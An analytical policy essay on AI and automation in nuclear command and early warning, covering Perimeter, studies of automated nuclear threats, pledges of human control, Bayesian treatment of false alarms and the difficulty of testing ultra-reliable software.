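Unlike a launch-on-warning system, Perimeter responded to explosions, so a false satellite alarm like the one in 1983 could not have satisfied its conditions. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow his death also had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But the conditions were not independent. One explosion, even an accidental one, might have cut the link while the leaders were unharmed. The decision to retaliate would then have rested with an official who had little information beyond the sensor readings and nobody to call.

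It is debatable how automatic Perimeter is. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous, but the abstract of their earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), counted it among automated launch systems. They define automated nuclear use as a launch without further human intervention once the system is on, and Perimeter does not meet that definition. It is also unclear how much freedom the official had. If standing orders required him to fire, he added little judgment. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the system may be active in some form today.

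### The case for an American equivalent

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically. In their view, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could leave so little time to respond that an attack might kill the president or cut communications before any order was given. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike first. An automated system would remove that temptation, because killing the country's leaders would no longer prevent retaliation.

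This proposal seems to conflict with Lin's statement that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. Lin may not consider it serious, or he may not count a system as deciding to launch if, like Perimeter, it leaves the final step to a person.

Lowther and McGiffin are worried about command, and one reply is that people can stand in for a dead president. This is a stronger reply than saying that American submarines would survive a first strike, because a surviving submarine still needs an order. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz mention. An officer with that authority might fire without good cause, but he can at least notice that something makes no sense.

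Critics also point to failures of automation in other fields. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be reversed. A hacker might also trigger an automated system to start a war between two enemies, or disable it so that a country could not respond to a first strike.

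The risk of acting on a false warning depends largely on what would trigger the American system. If it waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, it would avoid most false warnings. If it launched on warning, it would need sensors that were almost never wrong, and the lack of time meant to justify the system would also keep anyone from catching an error. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) prefer to make retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which they call the surest protection against automated threats. To solve the problem Lowther and McGiffin raise, the means of sending orders would also have to be made harder to destroy.

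### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use, in which a state automates its nuclear weapons to coerce other states.

A threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out invites destruction in return. Strategists compare the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has a good chance of winning. An automated launch system might work the same way, since a computer runs its program whether or not the result is suicidal.

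The experiments presented British participants with a crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second added that the automated system was on.

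| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Comparison | Different people judged each threat | Different people judged each threat | Each MP judged both |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 39.1% with, 38.5% without; not significant |
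| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 28.2% with, 26.3% without; not significant |

In the first study, 20% of participants who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the non-automated threat. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it.

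The wording of that study may have favored the hypothesis, because the automated version included a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence in the later studies, since a real system might include an override. The effect on belief remained among the public, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

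The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They found the automated threat no more believable but were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the attacker, or an unprecedented threat may have given them a better excuse to offer voters. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only 117 people and particularly since the difference on the full seven-point scale was just 0.18.

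Automation also mattered less, in some respects, than making the threat explicit. According to *Out of the Loop*, all participants first read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35% thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat, automated or not. Among MPs, the average estimate rose from 34.3% to 38.5% when the threat became explicit and hardly changed when it became automated. Writing for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects of automation as "meaningful but modest", which seems right.

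### More believable and more feared

For a threat to work, the target must believe both that crossing the line will bring the punishment and that respecting the line will avoid it. Among the public, automation strengthened the first belief and weakened the second.

In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after crossing the line by 12.3 points, and the perceived chance of an accident without crossing it by a little over 13. The gap between the two dangers therefore did not grow. Someone who cared only about that gap had no new reason to back down, but opposition to crossing the line rose anyway. Perhaps participants thought giving way would end the crisis and get the machine switched off. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that fear of an accident may itself help the state making the threat.

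The public thus trusted the machine more to fire when it was supposed to and less to hold fire when it wasn't. Asking only whether they trusted it would not have revealed this difference.

MPs did not share the public's greater fear of accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz think policymakers may have more faith than the public does in the tests a state would run before using an automated system. They conclude that leaders may be a little less hesitant to adopt one than some analysts assume. That is worrying if the tests don't deserve such faith, and the MPs' views are not good evidence that they do, since few MPs are experts on nuclear weapons.

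A real government would also have to prove that its machine existed. It would be unlikely to publish the source code, and it could keep full control while claiming to have automated its forces. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an adversary might consider backing down if there is a reasonable chance that the claim is true. But they told participants that two intelligence services had confirmed the claim, so their experiments did not test how people respond to a doubtful one.

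### What governments have promised

Several nuclear states have promised human control, but their promises cover different functions.

The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 has the broadest wording. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. This seems to cover both the warning centres that inform the decision and the launch crews that execute it. France and Britain endorsed similar language with the United States that year. Britain has separately promised "human political control" of its weapons at all times.

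In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed a narrower statement, which affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan, in his 2025 article, cited it as evidence of a consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch. The statement covers authorisation but does not mention execution, warning or advice. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

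In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This declaration is weaker than a prohibition, and it does not rule out software that informs the decision.

The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with Resolution 80/23, which Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes as a call for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. Such resolutions do not bind states. The Russian news site reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, and that these states objected that vague language could restrict military development. Citing the South China Morning Post, the site also reports that Russia, China and the United States were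 discussing an agreement on human control around a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. A Russian commitment would fill the largest gap in the existing promises.

Current American policy is less clear, since the 2022 review belongs to an earlier administration. The head of Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that humans would keep authority over decisions. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that after Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the Chinese account said that AI "must be kept under human control", while the American account announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI in planning, intelligence and office work, though progress continues, for instance in protecting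 NC3 from cyberattack.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi could so easily promise to leave the decision to humans because neither would ever have considered handing it to a machine. That is probably true in ordinary times, but a leader losing a war might consider it, especially if he believed that automation would make his threats work. A promise made beforehand could therefore still have some value.

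The phrase "in the loop" leaves the person's role unclear. Lin asks whether the loop includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets, and finds no clear answer. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that the United States and China agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different amounts of automation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes in the same article that only humans be allowed to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems.

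Sisson's proposal covers actions that most of the official promises don't. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also supported nuclear forces, their owner might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, even though no AI was involved in nuclear command. The New Republic raises a similar worry about "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before anyone fires them. A state could keep a human in charge of all its warheads and still use AI to predict an enemy's launch and help disable the missiles first. The enemy would then have a reason to fire early.

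### Influence without authority

Jack Shanahan thinks attention to launch authority may miss the main danger. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, delivered in Washington on 11 September 2026, he argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, acts on people's behalf and shapes "what commanders believe to be true" (Shanahan, 2026). AI can do all three without being given authority over a weapon.

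He distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. Advanced AI can affect both, in different ways. A rule that reserves every decision for a human formally protects the exercise of authority, but it doesn't cover where the human's information comes from.

Shanahan expects advanced models to increase automation bias, but he considers another danger, "epistemic capture", more insidious. The phrase seems to mean that a person's whole picture of the situation has come to depend on the machine. Someone with automation bias accepts an alert too readily but could still check it against other information, whereas under epistemic capture that information would have come through the same software. Suppose a commander doubts an AI's warning of an attack and turns to the intelligence summary, the map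 of enemy forces and the advice of her staff. If AI prepared the summary and the map, and her staff relied on both, she may feel that she has been careful when she has consulted the same source several times.

Human staffs also filter what leaders learn, and whole governments have made collective mistakes without computers. But human advisers have different training and rivalries, and some of them like to disagree with colleagues. If several staffs adopt the same model, they may lose some of this variety without noticing. Shanahan bases this warning on experience, not measurement, and says only that the worst risks "may" arise this way.

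If he is right, somebody must decide which information will reach the commander without passing through the machine, as well as which decisions the machine may not make. In 1979 American leaders had raw satellite data that the training tape had not affected. A modern command could deliberately protect such a source and require its crews to consult it before they endorse an automated assessment.

### Lin's five principles

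Lin turns these concerns into principles to guide governments. He starts from the premise that humans remain the most important element in nuclear command. He prefers "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "in the loop" because, even without exact definitions, they draw attention to what the person contributes, which for Lin includes wisdom, compassion and mercy. He adds that people who do not fear nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make decisions about it.

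His second principle is that the risk depends on the forces and doctrine around the AI, so giving up silo-based missiles would make false warnings less dangerous.

His third is that states are unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in this field, because they could not verify them. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard or impossible to verify, but they still favour a binding one, with matching domestic laws, because a state would face worse consequences for breaking a formal promise. The two positions are closer than they look, since a legal promise may restrain a government that worries about its reputation, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it for its survival.

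Lin's fourth principle is that states can reduce the risks of their own AI by choosing its uses carefully. He gives six conditions that each make a use less risky. Lin himself discusses maintenance and recommendations, and the table extends his conditions to the filter for false missile tracks. Many of the table's entries are rough judgments.

| Condition | Predicting when a part will fail | Removing false missile tracks | Recommending a response to an attack |
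|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Yes | No | No |
| Similar commercial software exists | Yes | In part | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Seldom | Minutes at most |
| Facts can show whether the output was right | Yes | Usually | No |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | Yes, with more labour | Only if staff stay in practice |
| Something independent can limit the damage | Yes | Other sensors | The leader's refusal |

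Lin says that the conditions can't be measured on a common scale, but also that a use of AI makes more sense the more of them it meets. Counting them could mislead. As he points out, an AI that launched missiles would be less risky if someone could disable a missile fired by mistake, but it would still be a terrible idea. The condition about how serious a mistake would be should probably come first, and the others should be used to judge how much protection against a serious mistake is needed.

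The fifth principle is that AI can sometimes strengthen human control. The US Department of Defense continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, including debt, drug use, crime and mental illness. Software could search the incoming records and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm the identity of someone entering a weapons site, for instance by the way they walk. A wrong flag might keep a good officer from her post for some time, but her superiors can correct that. A missed case could leave an unreliable person close to a nuclear weapon, so someone still has to look for what the software overlooks.

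## Working out how much belief an alarm deserves

If unreliable officers are rare, most of the officers that screening software flags will be reliable, even if the software seldom errs. A small error rate among the many reliable officers produces more flags than the few unreliable ones do. Similarly, real nuclear attacks are so rare that an alarm from an excellent warning system can still be more likely false than true, so a crew that doubts it is not necessarily biased against machines.

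### Bayes' rule and an illustration

Bayes' rule gives the belief that an alarm deserves. In words, take all the alarms a system would give over a very long time and work out what share of them real attacks would cause. In symbols, with A for an attack and W for a warning during some short period such as a day:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

P(A | W) is the probability of an attack given the warning. P(A), called the prior, is the probability of an attack before anyone has seen the warning. For rare events the rule reduces to yearly rates. If attacks come at a rate of a per year, the system detects a share d of them, and it gives f false alarms a year, then:

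belief = (a × d) / (a × d + f)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one real attack per 1,000 years, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm a year. An alarm here means a warning of attack, not one of the thousands of tracks a crew sees each month. Over 100,000 years, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give 100,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its 100,099 alarms, or about 0.1%, would be real.

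If this system checks for an attack once a minute, it is right more than 99.999% of the time, but nearly all of its correct answers are "no attack", which is easy to get right. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Prove It Before You Use It*, an essay on nuclear retaliation, that a long run of such answers can convince operators that a system is more accurate than it is.

The table shows how belief changes with the false-alarm rate and the attack rate.

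| False alarms | Peacetime: one attack per 1,000 years | Crisis: one attack per 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.1% | 9% |
| One per century | 9% | 91% |
| One per 10,000 years | 91% | 99.9% |

The crisis rate is less extreme than it looks, since it implies about a 0.4% chance that a two-week crisis ends in an attack. Even so, an operator can be right to dismiss a warning one month and right to take an identical warning from the same equipment seriously the next. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of Petrov's satellites, but if it was one a year and the crisis column is about right, his 50/50 estimate that the alarm was real was too high.

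### Two kinds of sensor

The peacetime system, which has one false alarm a year, could use a second sensor to check the first. Suppose the second sensor detects 99% of attacks, wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, and makes errors independently of the first. Over 100,000 years, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and 100 of the 100,000 false ones. So 98 of the 198 confirmed alarms, or about 50%, would be real. To do as well alone, the first sensor would have to cut its false alarms from one a year to one per 1,000 years.

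This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology. The definition that the Congressional Research Service quotes requires the two sources to be "independent", and this is the most important requirement because it makes a single cause less likely to produce a false alarm in both. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects radio waves that bounce off an object. Sunlight on high clouds, the probable cause of the 1983 alarm, can trigger the satellite but not the radar.

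A second infrared satellite helps less. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command document on missile warning that Hayes's institute obtained through a freedom of information request. In the American system for warning troops abroad, satellite coverage of an area gets the top rating only if two satellites can see the whole area from different angles. The different angles help to locate a missile and may expose a reflection that depends on the viewing angle, but a large explosion on the ground looks hot from every direction.

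The result is also sensitive to small departures from independence. If 1% of false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors, then of the 100,000 false alarms, 1,000 pass the second check for that reason and about 99 pass by chance. A confirmed alarm is then real in 98 cases out of 1,197, or about 8%. Even if the second sensor never made an independent error, that figure would rise only to about 9%. At one false alarm a year, the shared fault would appear about once a century, so a crew could serve for decades without seeing it.

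Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, argued in 1987 that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they shared a way of failing, according to the summary in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3* (2018).

The shared cause may lie outside the sensors, in computers that process both data streams, which is where the training tape entered in 1979. The cause may also be deliberate. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear rival to hide real missiles from the sensors, and a weaker state or terrorist group to fake an attack, perhaps to start a war between two other states. Someone who fakes an attack will try to fake it on every sensor at once, so a low rate of chance errors does not protect against deception.

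### What happens if an AI merges the data

Software that merges the satellite and radar data can become a shared cause of error. If it has learned to classify some harmless pattern as an attack, the crew has no second report to contradict it, because a single confidence score has replaced the two reports. Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional sergeant in 2028 who has always settled his doubts by checking the raw sensor data. His new machine-learning tools no longer show him that data, and he has less than two minutes to report.

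Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, mention three advantages of merging the two sensor streams: less noise, faster detection and the ability to carry on if one sensor fails. An algorithm might also pick up signals too weak for either sensor to report alone. But it has to account for how often both streams are wrong at once. If it treats their errors as independent, it will report 50% in the example above, where the right answer is 8%. Experience won't correct this mistake if the shared fault appears only once a century.

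Richter and Tom write about China, which has both warning radars and infrared satellites and so could require each to confirm the other. They found several papers by researchers with ties to the Chinese military that use AI to combine measurements from many sensors into a single output. They found few signs that the military keeps the two kinds of evidence apart, and conclude that it is not making robust dual phenomenology a priority, though they admit that a confident judgment is difficult. That is a lot to infer from technical journals, which publish engineering research but not launch procedures.

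Two of the signs they looked for, a separate assessment for each type of sensor and a merged verdict that only advises, would make a good design rule anywhere. A crew that sees the separate assessments can notice when they disagree.

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. That would help if one training set were bad, but much less if all the algorithms received the same corrupted feed, or if all the training sets came from simulations built on the same mistaken intelligence about an enemy's missiles. Falcone and colleagues think developers will have to rely on simulations because real launches are too rare to train on.

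### Nobody knows the prior

The obvious objection to all these percentages is that they start from a made-up attack rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of how to interpret warning signals, treats probability as a degree of belief and accepts that the figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them.

A crew can judge a lot about an alarm without knowing the exact probability of an attack. An alarm from a single sensor is more likely real than false only if attacks happen more often than false alarms. With one false alarm a year, that means more than one attack a year. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and if attacks came even once every ten years on average, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about one in 3,000. In peacetime, then, doubt is the right response to such an alarm under any prior that fits the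 historical record.

The record helps much less in a crisis. Perkovich (2026), a scholar of nuclear policy, recalls that Soviet leaders put their missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days in March 1969, during border clashes with China. A state may raise its alert level because it intends to launch, wants to show that the situation is grave, or fears being hit first. An observer who interprets the alert only as preparation for an attack may set the prior probability of one far too high.

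The prior probability of an attack also differs from the rate of a disease because the enemy can respond to it. If everyone dismisses peacetime alarms, peacetime becomes a better time to attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* criticizes a "lasting disdain for the surprise first strike" and cites complacent operator training as evidence. The criticism of training may well be fair, but disbelief helps an attacker only if it prevents retaliation, and American submarines at sea could retaliate later.

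Crises make false alarms more frequent as well as attacks more likely, and how much belief an alarm deserves depends on the ratio between the two rates. If a crisis made both attacks and false alarms 100 times more frequent, an alarm from the system with one false alarm a year would still deserve 0.1% belief. If attacks became 100 times more frequent but false alarms only ten times, it would deserve about 1%. The figures in the table's crisis column are therefore too high if the false-alarm rate also rises.

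A 2011 instruction requires operators who warn troops abroad to take two separate actions before they release a missile report, which guards against releasing one by accident. Hayes notes that the site commander may allow a single action in a crisis or war. This saves a little time but makes mistaken reports more likely when people are readiest to believe them.

### Setting a threshold

Belief alone does not settle what to do, because missing a real attack has a cost too. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the cost of launching on a false alarm, and M the cost of holding fire when the attack is real. Launching has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Launching is the lesser evil only if:

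p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. If launching on a false alarm were nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold would be 90%, and if it were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 99%. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* uses a related test, which compares how likely the signal would be with and without an attack.

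M is easy to overstate. Launching does not stop the missiles already on their way, so M excludes most of the harm of the attack. It includes only the harm added by holding fire, which comes from losing missiles in their silos and from the chance that nobody survives to order retaliation. F is the harm of an entire nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. For a country with submarines that can retaliate later, the threshold is probably well above 90%. In the peacetime example, even two fully independent sensors reached only 50%.

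When the same satellites warn American troops abroad of short-range missiles, missing a missile becomes the worse error, because it may kill soldiers, while a false alarm only sends them to a shelter. The 2011 instruction therefore allows more false reports there in return for speed, but leaves "little room for error" in strategic warning. It also states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

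Russia has reason to set a lower threshold. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) treats the vulnerability of Russian strategic forces to a first strike as a central problem, and more vulnerable forces mean a larger M. Russia may also have weaker evidence to act on. *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (Washington Monthly, 2022) reports that Russia lacks dual phenomenology, "at least not reliably". Both sources are some years old, but if they still hold, Russia has more reason to act quickly and is also more likely to be wrong.

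### Waiting for proof

A state can also arrange its forces so that it loses less by waiting. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American policies, from launching only after an impact to launching on warning. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond. They treated the choice of policy as a trade-off between those two errors.

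The case for launching early rests on survival and deterrence. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* argues that Vladimir Putin might strike American missile silos in a crisis. Keeping the missiles on alert, with the option to launch them before they are hit, would preserve the force and discourage him from trying. The article is a reply to Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp's *Launch Under Attack*, also in War on the Rocks. That article argues that the option adds nothing when an attack is real, because the United States would respond anyway, and makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false.

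Montoya and Kemp are right if the United States could still respond. An attack that killed the president or cut communications could prevent a response. To address this problem, James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that the president be able to order a delayed response, an option he called "decide under attack".

In Falcone and colleagues' version of the idea, a president who received a warning could order submarines and land-based missiles to prepare a delayed strike, while keeping the bombers on the ground to limit escalation. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike. If it proved real and the president died, the strike could still go ahead. Proof that the warning was real might come from further sensors or from confirmation that a weapon had hit.

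A confirmed detonation is very strong evidence, because detecting one relies on different physics from the satellite's heat sensor and the radar. It would not show who was responsible, because the bomb could be a terrorist's. Falcone and colleagues want to use some of the extra time to establish where a weapon came from.

Cancellation is a weak point in the plan. If the strike goes ahead unless the president stops it, a false alarm followed by a communications failure could start a war. Falcone and colleagues recognize that an enemy might fake an attack on several systems and then cut the communication links, but they argue that other means of communication would still work because no missiles would have landed. That is probably true, but they don't specify what the forces should do if they hear nothing. It would be safer to require evidence of a detonation before any strike, as the Soviet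 Perimeter system did, and some sign that the detonation was part of a larger attack.

Waiting also does not save the missiles that would be destroyed in their silos. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. They add that the United States would then have more warheads per remaining target, because many Russian silos would be empty. Fewer missiles would survive if Russia aimed more warheads at each silo, and *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* predicted that Russia would stop observing treaty limits on its forces.

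The hardest disagreement is about deterrence. By the time an alarm sounds, either deterrence has failed or there is no attack, so its value should count when choosing a policy, but not when deciding how to respond to the alarm. If a mistaken launch is about as terrible as an attack, launch on warning is worthwhile only if it prevents more attacks than it causes mistaken launches. If there would be one attack per 1,000 years without launch on warning, the policy would have to cause fewer than one mistaken launch per 1,000 years, even if it prevented every attack.

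Supporters can reply that attacks would be far more frequent without the policy, but nobody can check this. Another War on the Rocks article suggests that no hostile leader would gamble on a surprise strike when American communications are built to ensure retaliation. Threatening to retaliate half an hour sooner would probably do little more to deter such a leader. For the United States, the case for waiting is therefore stronger than the case for the policy, provided that orders can still get through after an attack. Russia has less reason to wait because its forces are more vulnerable.

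### Estimates of war by false alarm

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often false alarms might lead to war between the United States and Russia. They counted cases in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In one version of their model this can happen at any time, and in another only during a crisis.

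| Estimated probability per year | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The false-alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. First indications from one sensor system prompted between 43 and 255 conferences a year. More serious conferences, called when a second sensor system seemed to corroborate the first, took place twice a year in three of the seven years and not at all in the other four. They averaged a little under one a year, close to the rate in the illustration above.

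Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian warning systems work much like American ones. They took one crisis per 50 years as most likely, with a range from zero to three, and assumed each would last 13 to 30 days. They also assumed that leaders require evidence from both satellites and radar in calm times but may accept evidence from only one in a crisis, which loses the second sensor's check when tension is highest.

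The weakest inputs are the chance that a serious false alarm reaches the president as an apparent attack, and the chance that a president then launches. If an event has not happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues' method gives it an average probability of 1 in n + 2 next time. The estimate is 1 in 32 after 30 serious alarms without such an escalation, and 1 in 12 after ten. A warning system with fewer false alarms therefore gets a higher estimated chance that the next one will escalate, which partly cancels the benefit of having fewer. They acknowledge this effect, which reflects a shortage of data, not leaders' behavior.

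They think some of their inputs are probably too high, but that they may have underestimated the total because they left out many ways for things to go wrong. The absence of such a war in the 37 years from 1975 doesn't settle the question, since the chance of that would be about 47% at a risk of 2% a year and about 7% at 7% a year. Better evidence may exist in classified files. The National Security Archive reports that the Pentagon classified one of Bruce Blair's studies of launch on warning so highly that nobody has managed to find it.

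In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett later included false alarms among 14 interrelated scenarios for how a nuclear war might begin. The 2013 estimates therefore cover only part of the total risk.

Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and trends. One trend is that the estimated risk falls when there is more time to decide. They assumed that the time a crew needs to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. If the average is two minutes, for example, about 8% of false alarms remain unresolved after five minutes, but only 0.7% after ten. When they modelled both countries moving their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would lengthen flight times and so the time for a decision, the median estimate fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, even though the warning systems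 were no more accurate.

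## Testing the system and stating what the tests cannot show

How much to trust an alarm depends on how often the system gives false ones. Testers can measure that rate by running the system and counting its false alarms. This works well for equipment that errs every week but badly for equipment that errs once a century, because a good system and a mediocre one will both usually run for a few years without a mistake.

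### How long a clean test has to run

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, start from a simple model of failure. A program receives a stream of inputs, each with the same small probability p of triggering a fault. The chance of getting through n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np). The same model works in years instead of inputs. If false alarms come at a constant rate of r a year, then:

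P(no false alarms in T years) = e^(−rT)

Now suppose a test of T years produces no false alarms. The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which such a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the limit is:

r = 3 / T

T is measured in system-years, so ten copies running for 30 years give 300. A single false alarm during the test increases the required T by more than half.

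| Claim to support at 95% confidence | System-years needed with no false alarm | System-years needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| At most one false alarm a year | 3 | 4.7 |
| At most one per century | 300 | About 470 |
| At most one per 10,000 years | 30,000 | About 47,000 |

The 95% means that if the true rate is above the limit, fewer than one such test in 20 will come out clean. A system that averages exactly one false alarm per century will fail a 300-year clean-run test 19 times out of 20, and one with a tenth of that rate will still fail about a quarter of the time.

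Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to ask what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees T years without a failure, should believe the system has a 50% chance of running another T years without one. After 300 years without a failure, the chance of another 100 is 75%. For this observer, the 95% limit on the failure rate is again 3/T, so the choice of method matters little unless the observer starts with a strong opinion.

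Developers can't wait 300 years, so they need another way to accumulate system-years. Running extra copies helps less than it seems to, because ten computers fed by the same satellites process the same images of clouds and will make the same mistake on the same night. Testing the software on old recordings is better. If a state had 40 years of satellite data and its software processed all of it without a false alarm, the upper limit on its false alarm rate would be about one per 13 years. That is still well above one per century, and the result counts only if the developers did not use the same recordings to build the software.

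### Why very high reliability is so hard to show

Butler and Finelli call software ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. A rate of one false alarm per century, or about one per million hours, is too high to qualify, but a rate of one per 10,000 years is low enough.

The main example is an aircraft computer whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Its average time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

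Finding and fixing faults doesn't help developers meet the aircraft requirement much faster. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, one program still failed on 0.08% of inputs after six bugs had been removed. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are rare, and removing one of them improves the program very little. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 100 such faults would have an error about every 50 years.

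Computers have become much faster since 1993, so a developer can now simulate a very long test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but argue that the test itself is then open to doubt, because the equipment that runs it may be faulty, and so may the "test oracle", the method for deciding whether each answer was right. A developer could simulate 30,000 years in a month, but the result would be worth little to someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the simulation left out something important.

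### What redundancy, proof and past success add

Redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote, may not solve the problem because the versions can fail together. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

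Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence that using separate versions can still deliver some improvement over a single version. The size of that improvement is hard to show. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and developers who took this as a sign of independence would claim the system was about 300 times more reliable than it was.

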